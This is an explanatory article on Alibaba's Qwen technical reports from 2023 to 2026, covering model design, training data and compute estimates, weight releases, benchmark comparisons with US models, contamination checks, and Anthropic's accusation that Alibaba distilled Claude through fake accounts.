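# Alibaba's Qwen technical reports as a record of Chinese open-weight progress, 2023–2026

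## What the Qwen reports are and how they have been used

Qwen is a family of large language models made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. These models are neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. The name is short for Qianwen, which Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) translate as "thousands of prompts" in *Qwen Technical Report*, published in September 2023. Alibaba's Qwen Team, which builds the models, has since published three other general reports and a larger number on specialized models for images, speech, code and mathematics. Anyone can download most of the models.

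In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how the model scored. The Qwen Team posts its reports on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers without peer review. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which covers the second generation, describes the model's design, training and test results, with short passages on safety near the end. The reports look much like academic papers, but they are written by the developer, which chooses what to disclose, runs most of the tests and has a product to promote. Still, few other documents give a dated account of successive models from inside a Chinese laboratory, so the reports are an obvious place to look for evidence of how fast Chinese AI is moving.

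### How a model is built, and the terms for it

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Bai and colleagues built their list of tokens from an existing vocabulary by adding common Chinese characters and words and splitting numbers into single digits. The resulting vocabulary had about 152,000 entries and has stayed close to that size through the later reports.

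Training has two parts. In pre-training, the first and longer part, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following a user's instructions. Post-training turns it into an instruct model (called a "chat model" in the 2023 report). In post-training, Qwen2 learned to imitate good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) adds a "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Developers publish scores for both base and instruct models, but the two are not comparable because post-training can change a score a great deal. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in both parts.

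Many Qwen models since 2024 are mixtures of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. Yang and colleagues write it out for Qwen2. Certain layers contain many small networks $E_1, \dots, E_n$, the experts. For each token $x$ a gating network $G$ scores the experts, and the scores become probabilities $p = \mathrm{softmax}(G(x))$. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities do any work, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

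$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}_k(p)} p_i E_i(x)$$

In Qwen2's version, the gate picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, and 8 further shared experts process every token. The model has 57 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 14 billion per token, so it is named Qwen2-57B-A14B, with "A" for active. Models without experts are called dense and use all their parameters for every token. In this series, a large increase in total parameters can therefore come with a much smaller increase in computation per token.

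A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. Its weakness is contamination, which occurs when the questions or answers are in the training data. The model may then have memorized them and score too high. Bai and colleagues tried to limit this by deleting instruction examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets they used. People also usually use benchmarks to estimate the capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best US ones, in points or months.

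Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. With enough hardware, outsiders can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. They generally cannot rebuild it, because the training data and code may stay private. Bai and colleagues called their release "open-source", while Yang and colleagues also use the more exact term "open-weight". A closed, or proprietary, model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Customers use it through an app or an API, an interface for other programs.

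Licences add another layer. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, permits commercial use with few conditions. Alibaba's own licences have been more restrictive.

### The four general reports

The table gives the models in each general report, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Report | Models | Licence of the open weights | Kept closed or left out of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, September 2023 | 1.8B, 7B, 14B | Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen licence | 1.8B, and the coding and mathematics versions, not in the initial release |
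| Qwen2, July 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B, 57B-A14B | Apache 2.0; Tongyi Qianwen licence for 72B | None of the five |
| Qwen2.5, December 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Apache 2.0; "Qwen Research" for 3B, "Qwen" for 72B | Qwen2.5-Turbo, Qwen2.5-Plus |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 | None of the eight |

The largest open model in the reports grew from 14 billion parameters to 235 billion in twenty months, though the 235-billion model activates only 22 billion per token, fewer than the earlier 72-billion dense models. Alibaba also loosened its licences over this period. Until Qwen3, it did not release its largest dense models, which competitors would most have wanted to build on, under Apache 2.0.

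*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) contains the exception to the general openness. It describes seven open dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, Turbo and Plus, both available only through Alibaba Cloud. The Qwen3 report later revealed that Plus, one of its baselines, has 271 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

### Specialized reports

Besides its general reports, the team writes reports on models for one kind of input or task. Vision came first, with Qwen-VL in 2023, and Qwen2.5-VL followed in 2025. Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) and Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) cover coding, and Qwen2.5-Math (2024) covers mathematics. The first general report had chapters on code and mathematics before either subject had separate papers.

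Audio has recently been the steadiest series of Qwen reports. Qwen-Audio dates from 2023. In January 2026, *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a speech recognition model, and in April, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described an "Omni" model, which handles sound and images as well as text. Eleven of the thirteen core contributors to the January report are also core contributors to the April one. So at least one group within Qwen kept writing full reports in 2026, which makes the lack of full reports on the main models more noticeable.

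### From general reports to launch posts

Alibaba announced Qwen3.5 in a blog post in February 2026. As of early December, arXiv searches for Qwen3.5 and Qwen4 return narrower papers but no general technical report. Qwen3.8-Max, the August 2026 flagship, also launched without one, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which appeared the same month, describes in detail the design of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

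Alibaba had also released models without a general report before 2026. Qwen1.5, which came between the first two general reports, had only a blog post. So did Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) is a launch post that refers readers to the Qwen3 report, which was published four months earlier and covers other models. The gap at Qwen1.5 lasted one release, and a general report on Qwen2 followed. The 2026 gap has lasted longer, since Qwen3.5 has no general report and Qwen4 has none so far.

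This makes the series less useful as a historical record, and not only because detail is lost. arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, while a company can edit or remove a blog post. Much of what outsiders know about the models of late 2026 also comes second-hand, from news stories and summaries of the launch posts.

### Which flagships were open

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. It had released the weights of some earlier flagships but not others, although the summary line of *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." The dates in the table are those of the report or launch.

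| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Open | Qwen licence |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Plus, Qwen2.5-Turbo | Closed | Alibaba Cloud only |
| May 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| 2026, before August | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, text only | Custom licence |
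| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Alibaba's services only |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B (a small model) | Open | Apache 2.0 |

The word "flagship" causes part of the confusion. In the Qwen2.5 report, the team uses it only for the "open-weight flagship", the 72-billion-parameter model, although the closed Plus model was almost four times its size. Plus was not clearly better, since the open model beats it on nine of fifteen benchmarks in the Qwen3 report's comparison of base models. Alibaba already had closed models in 2024, but these results make it harder to argue that it was holding back its best.

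That changed with the Max line, which DeepLearning.AI dates to January 2025. It reports that Alibaba offered its Max models only through its own services, while opening smaller ones. Its earlier article, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, says the top tier closed in "late 2025", which fits Qwen3-Max but not the start of the line. The Qwen3 report's statement that all Qwen3 models are public under Apache 2.0 was correct in May 2025 but became outdated in September, when Alibaba added the closed Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters, to the family.

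When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, it promised to release the weights the following week, Yu Lei (于雷, 2026) reported in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* for the Chinese news site ifeng. This was the first Max-tier model Alibaba had opened. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. According to DeepLearning.AI, the downloadable version takes only text and lacks the full million-token context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of the version Alibaba sells, which also accepts images and video. The paid version's scores may therefore not apply to the open one. DeepLearning.AI also notes that the licence asks for attribution from businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies that earn over $50 million a year from selling access to the model, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement.

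Qwen4-Max has the same total size, with 71 billion active parameters. Its launch post promises only smaller Qwen4 models and does not mention opening the Max weights, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). In *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) also expected small and medium-sized models to follow in stages. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, arrived on 4 December and activates 3 billion parameters per token. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use and coding. It carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

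In November 2026, Alibaba went back to keeping its Max models closed after opening a single one about three months earlier. It never stopped opening smaller models. This affects what the general reports show about Chinese progress, because they describe mainly Alibaba's open models, which since 2025 have often not been its best. The open Qwen models also don't represent China as a whole. According to DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were among the Chinese laboratories that took turns leading in open-weight models while Alibaba kept its strongest models closed.

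### Followers, reuse and citations

The Qwen account on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had about 96,100 followers in mid-August 2026. Its page for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, had 436 likes within about two weeks of the launch. These figures show considerable interest in the models, but not how many people run them. That number is probably small for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepLearning.AI expects that few teams can serve it themselves and that most will benefit indirectly, through cheaper hosting by other companies and smaller models trained on its outputs.

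A major use of open weights is making derived models. The Qwen2.5 report counts over 100 downloadable models in that generation, all from Alibaba. Many are quantized copies, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Outside developers can also make such copies, or train a base model further for their own purposes. Shared code makes this easier. The Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-Max gives instructions for running it with Transformers and vLLM, two widely used open software packages. The model's label on that page, "qwen3_5_moe_text", refers to the previous generation's design, so developers whose tools already handle Qwen3.5 have much less work to do to support Qwen3.8-Max.

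A high citation count for a Qwen report is good evidence that researchers use the models, but very weak evidence that they have examined what Alibaba wrote about them. A researcher who fine-tunes a Qwen model, or tests a new method on one, cites the report to identify the model. The launch post for Qwen3-Max includes the line "Feel free to cite the following article if you find Qwen3-Max helpful." The Qwen Team follows the same convention in the Qwen3 report, citing the Qwen2.5 papers to identify the models that extracted text from documents and wrote synthetic training data, and Meta's and DeepSeek's reports to identify the competitors in the score tables. None of these citations involves checking the cited report's claims about data, scores or safety.

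## What the reports disclose about training data and compute

The four general reports disclose pre-training token counts most fully, and these counts grew twelvefold in twenty months. Bai and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3 trillion tokens and the two smaller versions on 2.2 and 2.4 trillion. Yang and colleagues used 7 trillion for Qwen2. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a count of 18 trillion, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 36 trillion. The vocabulary hardly changed, so a token covers about as much text in 2025 as in 2023 and the counts are comparable.

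More training text did not always produce a better model. While preparing Qwen2, the team loosened its quality threshold and got a set of 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was not significantly better than one trained on the stricter set of 7 trillion. The team therefore used the smaller set for its larger models, partly to save on training costs. It used the 12-trillion set for the smallest Qwen2 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The Qwen2 Technical Report gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't state the size of the test model. Still, the result suggests that by 2024 the team was limited by the quality of its text rather than the amount. Later increases in training data came with new ways of selecting and producing text.

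The Qwen3 Technical Report describes three stages of pre-training. The first used over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages, up from 29 languages for Qwen2.5. The second used about 5 trillion tokens with a higher share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. The third used hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents and increased the sequence length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

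### How older Qwen models help make the data

In 2023, Bai and colleagues removed duplicate pages, scored the rest with several models and checked samples by hand. From Qwen2 onwards, the team used its own earlier models for more and more of this work.

For Qwen2.5, the team used Qwen2 instruct models to score training documents on several aspects of quality and sort them by subject. It found that the web has far too much e-commerce, social media and entertainment content, often repetitive or machine-written, so it cut these down and raised the share of science and technology. For Qwen3, the team labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. It then trained small trial models to find the best data mixture, choosing individual documents where earlier work had chosen whole sources.

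Qwen3's training data also included text from PDF-like documents, which ordinary web scraping handles badly. Qwen2.5-VL, the vision model, extracted the text from a large number of these files, and Qwen2.5 then cleaned it up. The Qwen3 Technical Report says this added "trillions" of tokens but gives no more exact figure.

Alibaba also used older Qwen models to write new training text. For Qwen2.5, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart produced material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and reward models, which score answers, filtered out the weaker pieces. For Qwen3, the general, mathematical and coding versions of Qwen2.5 wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets in dozens of fields.

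*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) measures how much one of these steps helped, which the data sections of the general reports don't do for any of them. The team had an older coding model rewrite web pages as clean text, without advertisements and leftover page code, then compared training on the original and rewritten pages. Rewriting raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of short programs, from 54.4 to 63.1, and on MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages, from 36.0 to 48.4. On a third coding test the gain was under two points. When the team tried rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, the model sometimes invented references and web addresses, so the team limited rewriting to changes that keep the original content. The team also warns that too much synthetic text can make a model over-specialized and its answers less varied.

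### What the team withholds

Bai and colleagues list their sources as public web documents, encyclopedias, books and code. The later lists are no more specific. The team does not name a website, a book collection or an outside dataset in any of the four data sections, or say what share of the tokens came from each kind of source. For Qwen3, the team describes both the text from PDFs and the synthetic text as "trillions" of tokens, which implies at least 2 trillion of each. Together they would make up more than a tenth of the total if all of it went into training. The true share could be several times higher.

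The coding report is more specific. It names GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as sources, gives a cut-off date of 30 September 2025, and lists about 600 billion tokens of code from whole repositories. It gives the size of the full training mixture only as "trillions" of tokens.

These omissions limit what readers can learn from the series about Chinese progress. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the team changed the amount of text, its sources, the filters and the model design together. Without knowing the data mixture, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from better text. They also couldn't rebuild the data with the older Qwen models, most of which are open, because outsiders don't have the source documents. One of the reward models used to produce Qwen2.5's synthetic text is also proprietary.

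### Estimating the training compute

The team doesn't state total training compute in any of the four pre-training sections, but a standard approximation gives it from two figures that the reports do contain:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

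| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 3 trillion | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | 7 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ |

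The Qwen3 flagship took almost 40% less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B, as estimated by multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens. It was trained on twice as many tokens, but it is a mixture of experts that uses 22 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion. By the same estimate, it also took less compute than the dense Qwen3-32B, which has far fewer total parameters.

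Alibaba did not necessarily use less training compute overall for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5. The eight Qwen3 models took about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in total, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ for the seven open Qwen2.5 models if each was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens. If the closed Turbo and Plus models were too, the Qwen2.5 total rises to about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$, nearly the same as the Qwen3 total.

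Meta reports training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is about five times the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B and eight times the estimate for the Qwen3 flagship. The Qwen Team describes Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as competitive with the Llama model. If that is right, Alibaba achieved a similar result with far less compute.

The formula covers only the final pre-training run, so it leaves out post-training, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that the team used to choose its settings. It also ignores the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text. For Qwen, the most interesting omission is the compute that older models used to generate and label training data. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or 3% of the estimate for the Qwen3 flagship, and labelling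 30 trillion tokens takes additional compute. Part of the apparent reduction in compute relative to Llama is therefore compute that Alibaba used outside the final pre-training run.

### The one comparison in GPU hours

The four pre-training sections do not list the hardware, GPU hours or cost. The Qwen3 report does give GPU hours for one post-training step of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a comparison of two ways to improve it. Both methods started from the same version of the model, which had already been trained to imitate answers from larger Qwen3 models.

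One method was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. The other was on-policy distillation. The small model writes an answer, a larger "teacher" model calculates its own probability for each possible token at every step, and training moves the small model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The table gives the results on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

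| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours, probably because the teacher gives guidance on every token, while reinforcement learning gives a single reward at the end for a correct answer. Distillation also raised the share of the 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

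The comparison covers only mathematics and code, and the 1,800 hours don't include the time spent training the teacher. The team doesn't name the type of GPU, so the hours can't be converted into FLOP or money. The comparison still shows how valuable a strong teacher is, which helps explain why US companies object when others use their models as teachers.

### The accusation about Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. It told US senators that Qwen's laboratory had sent Claude almost 29 million queries through 25,000 fake accounts from April to June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic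 called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published the article on 25 June. Tian calls distillation a common technique across the industry and attributes the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". He is right that distillation is common, as Qwen3's own small models show, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and the use of its model without permission, which his defence doesn't address.

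Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how many of the answers were used in training, or for which model. The alleged campaign began about eleven months after the Qwen3 report, so even if Anthropic is entirely right, the campaign can't explain the results in any of the four general reports. It could be relevant to later models, such as Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max.

The general reports name only Qwen models as sources of synthetic pre-training text. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* is less specific about post-training, identifying the models that produced some of the mathematics and coding answers only as "LLMs". The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* mentions Anthropic's Claude Code as one of several coding programs in which the team ran practice tasks, but the teacher was a Qwen model.

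### How Qwen's disclosure compares with other reports

Many developers withhold the same things. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, audited 40 technical reports on open-weight models in November 2026. He drew them at random, with a quota for each period, from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Two language models from different companies read each report and listed what it presented as new and what it disclosed, with a quotation for every entry. A script checked that the quotations were real, and a third model settled disagreements.

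Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the compute, and 2 described the data mixture fully enough to rebuild it. Only the report on a model called OLMoE did all three. It includes a table of data sources and describes training on 5.1 trillion tokens with 256 H100 GPUs for about ten days. Twenty-eight of the reports made a total of 73 claims to a new design or training method. Only 19 of these claims came with a controlled test, which compares results with and without the new part at the same model size, data and number of tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison.

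No human has checked the models' coding. The models agreed fairly well on how each claim had been tested but poorly on the data mixture, so the count of two is the least certain figure in the audit.

The sample contains no Qwen report. Türkoğlu discusses Qwen2 and Qwen3 only outside the sample, to show how little their published code differs from Llama's and that the Qwen Team credits the sources of the parts it borrowed. The four general reports would still look typical by the audit's standards, since they give a token count but not the data mixture or total compute. They also contain the kind of untested claim that the audit counts. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reports, in almost the same sentence, both credit their mixture-of-experts designs with "substantial improvements in model performance across downstream tasks", but neither gives a with-and-without comparison alongside the claim.

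### What the Qwen3.8-Next paper tests and leaves out

The team's August 2026 paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, includes far more of these tests. It describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and another 51 billion in lookup tables for short token sequences.

One test concerns attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares a token with every earlier token, which becomes expensive in long texts. In three of every four layers, the new model instead uses Gated DeltaNet, a method that keeps a memory $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token $t$:

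$$S_t = \alpha_t \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ makes old content fade. The bracket partly erases what the memory stored under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ in its place, with $\beta_t$ setting the strength of both. The team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on 480 billion tokens each. Across nine benchmarks, the model with standard attention throughout averaged 49.9, the one with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8, and the one in which most layers attended only to nearby tokens averaged 51.2.

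In another experiment, the team trained with and without a gate that rescales the signals passing between layers, keeping the optimizer, the rest of the structure and the order of the data the same. At three times the best learning rate, the gate cut sudden jumps in the training error from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

The team also reports ideas that failed. In one, each layer read only two of four parallel signal paths to save memory traffic. This did almost no harm in pre-training, but quality clearly dropped after post-training, so the team abandoned it. Such results are directly useful to other developers and are better evidence of research skill than a high score for a finished model.

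The paper discloses less about data and compute than the 2025 report. It gives no data mixture, GPU hours or total token count. The team says only that the model used about a third of the training tokens and a ninth of the training FLOPs of its predecessor, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The ninth is roughly what the formula gives for a third of the active parameters and a third of the tokens. Estimating the total compute requires guessing the predecessor's token count. If it was 36 trillion, as for Qwen3, the new model used about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and if it was twice that, the estimate doubles.

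## Benchmark results and the distance to US models

The low compute estimates for Qwen models are impressive only if the models perform as well as Alibaba reports. Every general report compares them with American models, but the choice of competitors changes from one report to the next.

### What each report claims, and against whom

In 2023 the Qwen team compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model available, and reported that GPT-4 was clearly better. The table gives the scores that Bai and colleagues list for their largest chat model. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K has school math word problems, HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and BBH has difficult reasoning tasks.

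| Benchmark | Qwen-14B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.5 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| GSM8K | 59.3 | 78.2 | 91.4 |
| HumanEval | 43.9 | 73.2 | 86.6 |
| BBH | 58.7 | 70.1 | 86.7 |

In the same comparison, Qwen beat GPT-4 on only one benchmark, the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval (71.7 against 69.9). GPT-4 also came out ahead when the team asked three annotators to rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions.

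The main tables in the Qwen2 report include only open-weight models, and the strongest American one is Meta's Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-72B-Instruct beats it on 14 of 15 public benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also test Qwen2 on their own unpublished English questions, where it averages 72.9, behind Llama (74.1) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (76.1). They suggest that too little English training data caused this. Another possible cause is that public questions are easier to prepare for, deliberately or not. On the unpublished Chinese questions, Qwen2 is slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

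The Qwen2.5 Technical Report's main claim is that a 72-billion-parameter model performs comparably to Llama-3-405B, and the scores support it. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B beats Llama's on MMLU (86.1 against 85.2) and by more on MATH, a set of competition problems (62.1 against 53.8), but trails on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (58.1 against 61.6). Qwen wins five of the eight benchmarks with scores for both base models. The instruct versions are also close, with Qwen ahead on seven of thirteen benchmarks.

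The flagship tables in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* leave out GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models, although the abstract says the closed Qwen2.5-Plus competes with GPT-4o. The team published a comparison five months later in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which includes Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the open flagship, as an older baseline. That model beats a November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 9 of 23 benchmarks, and five of the nine are mathematics tests. So it trailed the leading US chat model overall but beat it in mathematics.

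In thinking mode, Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 81.5 on AIME'25, the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1 and 86.7 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test has only 30 questions, so the lead over o1 is less than one question, though the team averaged 64 attempts at each. Across the 23 benchmarks in the table, Qwen3 beats o1 on 17 and Gemini on 8. Among the general tests, it trails Gemini most on graduate-level science questions (71.1 against 84.0).

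The team bases its claim to compete with o3-mini mainly on a different model, Qwen3-32B, which it compares with o3-mini at the medium reasoning setting. It mentions o3 and Claude 3.7 in the introduction but includes neither in the flagship's table. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than two weeks before Alibaba released Qwen3, which may explain why o3 is missing. Even so, a reader who sees only the wins over o1 would underestimate the distance to the best US models.

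### How long Qwen took to match GPT-4

GPT-4's 2023 scores are a fixed target for dating Qwen's progress. For each score, the table lists the first open model in the general reports to reach it and the number of months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to that model's release.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | First open Qwen model to match it | Score | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.0 | Qwen2-72B, base | 84.2 | 15 |
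| GSM8K | 91.4 | Qwen2-72B, instruct | 93.2 | 15 |
| HumanEval | 86.6 | Qwen2.5-72B, instruct | 86.6 | 18 |
| BBH | 86.7 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, base | 88.9 | 25 |

These dates depend on small differences in score and on which version of Qwen2 is counted. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 86.0 on HumanEval, one problem short of matching GPT-4 three months earlier. The first two rows use different versions of Qwen2. The base model falls short of GPT-4 on GSM8K and the instruct model falls short on MMLU, so no single version passed GPT-4 on both until Qwen2.5.

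The source used for GPT-4's scores determines whether Qwen caught up first on MMLU or on HumanEval. Bai and colleagues took competing models' scores from official reports and from OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation project. OpenAI's 2023 report gave GPT-4 86.4 on MMLU and 67.0 on HumanEval. By those figures, Qwen took at most 11 months to match GPT-4 on HumanEval, where Qwen1.5-72B-Chat scored 71.3. It took 25 months on MMLU, where Qwen3 was the first Qwen model to pass 86.4.

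Scores also vary with test settings, such as the wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples a base model is usually given before each question. The Qwen Team reported a GSM8K score of 83.0 for Llama-3-70B in the Qwen2 report and 77.6 in the Qwen2.5 report, although Meta had not changed the model. Qwen2-72B's score went from 89.5 to 89.0, so its lead over Llama grew from 6.5 points to 11.4. The team used five worked examples the first time and four the second, which may account for part of the difference. For Qwen3's base models, the team tested every competitor with the same procedure, which makes those tables more reliable.

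Comparison with a fixed model also can't show the current gap. By the time Qwen3 passed GPT-4 on BBH, GPT-4 was two years old and US companies had released reasoning models that were far better at mathematics. Old benchmarks become less useful too once most models score above 90, because the few remaining points can't separate them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides its comparison of open and closed models into eras for this reason.

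### The team's own check for contamination

The scores mean little if the models saw the questions in training. For Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the team removed a training text $s_t$ if its longest common subsequence (LCS) with some test question $s_e$ met two conditions:

$$|\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 13 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 0.6 \times \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. For a question of 50 tokens and a longer training text, it must contain at least 30 tokens, or 60% of the question. The team added the 60% condition because a shared run of 13 tokens alone would catch ordinary formulas and lines of code. The condition makes the filter more lenient, and a thoroughly reworded or translated question can get through.

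Yang and colleagues then measured the remaining contamination using the stricter rule, which counts any shared run of 13 tokens. They compared scores on each full test with scores on the unflagged questions only.

| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Qwen2-72B, all questions | Qwen2-72B, unflagged only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 37.7% | 69.2 | 69.2 |
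| MATH | 31.7% | 69.0 | 74.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 29.6% | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| MMLU | 11.2% | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 93.2 | 92.8 |

If the model had memorized the flagged questions, removing them should have lowered its score. The largest drop on any of the nine benchmarks was 0.6 points, on the science test GPQA, and the MATH score rose. The MATH figures imply that Qwen2-72B solved about 57% of the flagged problems and 75% of the others. The team concludes that most flags are false alarms caused by common code and equations, which fits the results.

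Still, the check is weak for HumanEval, where only about 41 problems remain after filtering. On those, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 87.8, slightly above the model ten times its size. The check also compares questions within one benchmark, so it would miss an advantage that applies to every question, such as training on many reworded versions of the test. That possibility became more relevant with Qwen2.5, whose training data included large amounts of mathematics written by other models.

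### Two studies of Qwen2.5 and mathematics

In 2025, two groups of outside researchers found odd behaviour in Qwen2.5's mathematics models. Both worked mostly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning with rewards that carried little or no information about correct answers. Its score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The same uninformative rewards often produced no gain in Llama or in OLMo, an American model with public training data. The researchers hypothesize that training brought out skills Qwen already had. As evidence, they note that the share of answers in which Qwen wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, rose from 65% to over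 90%.

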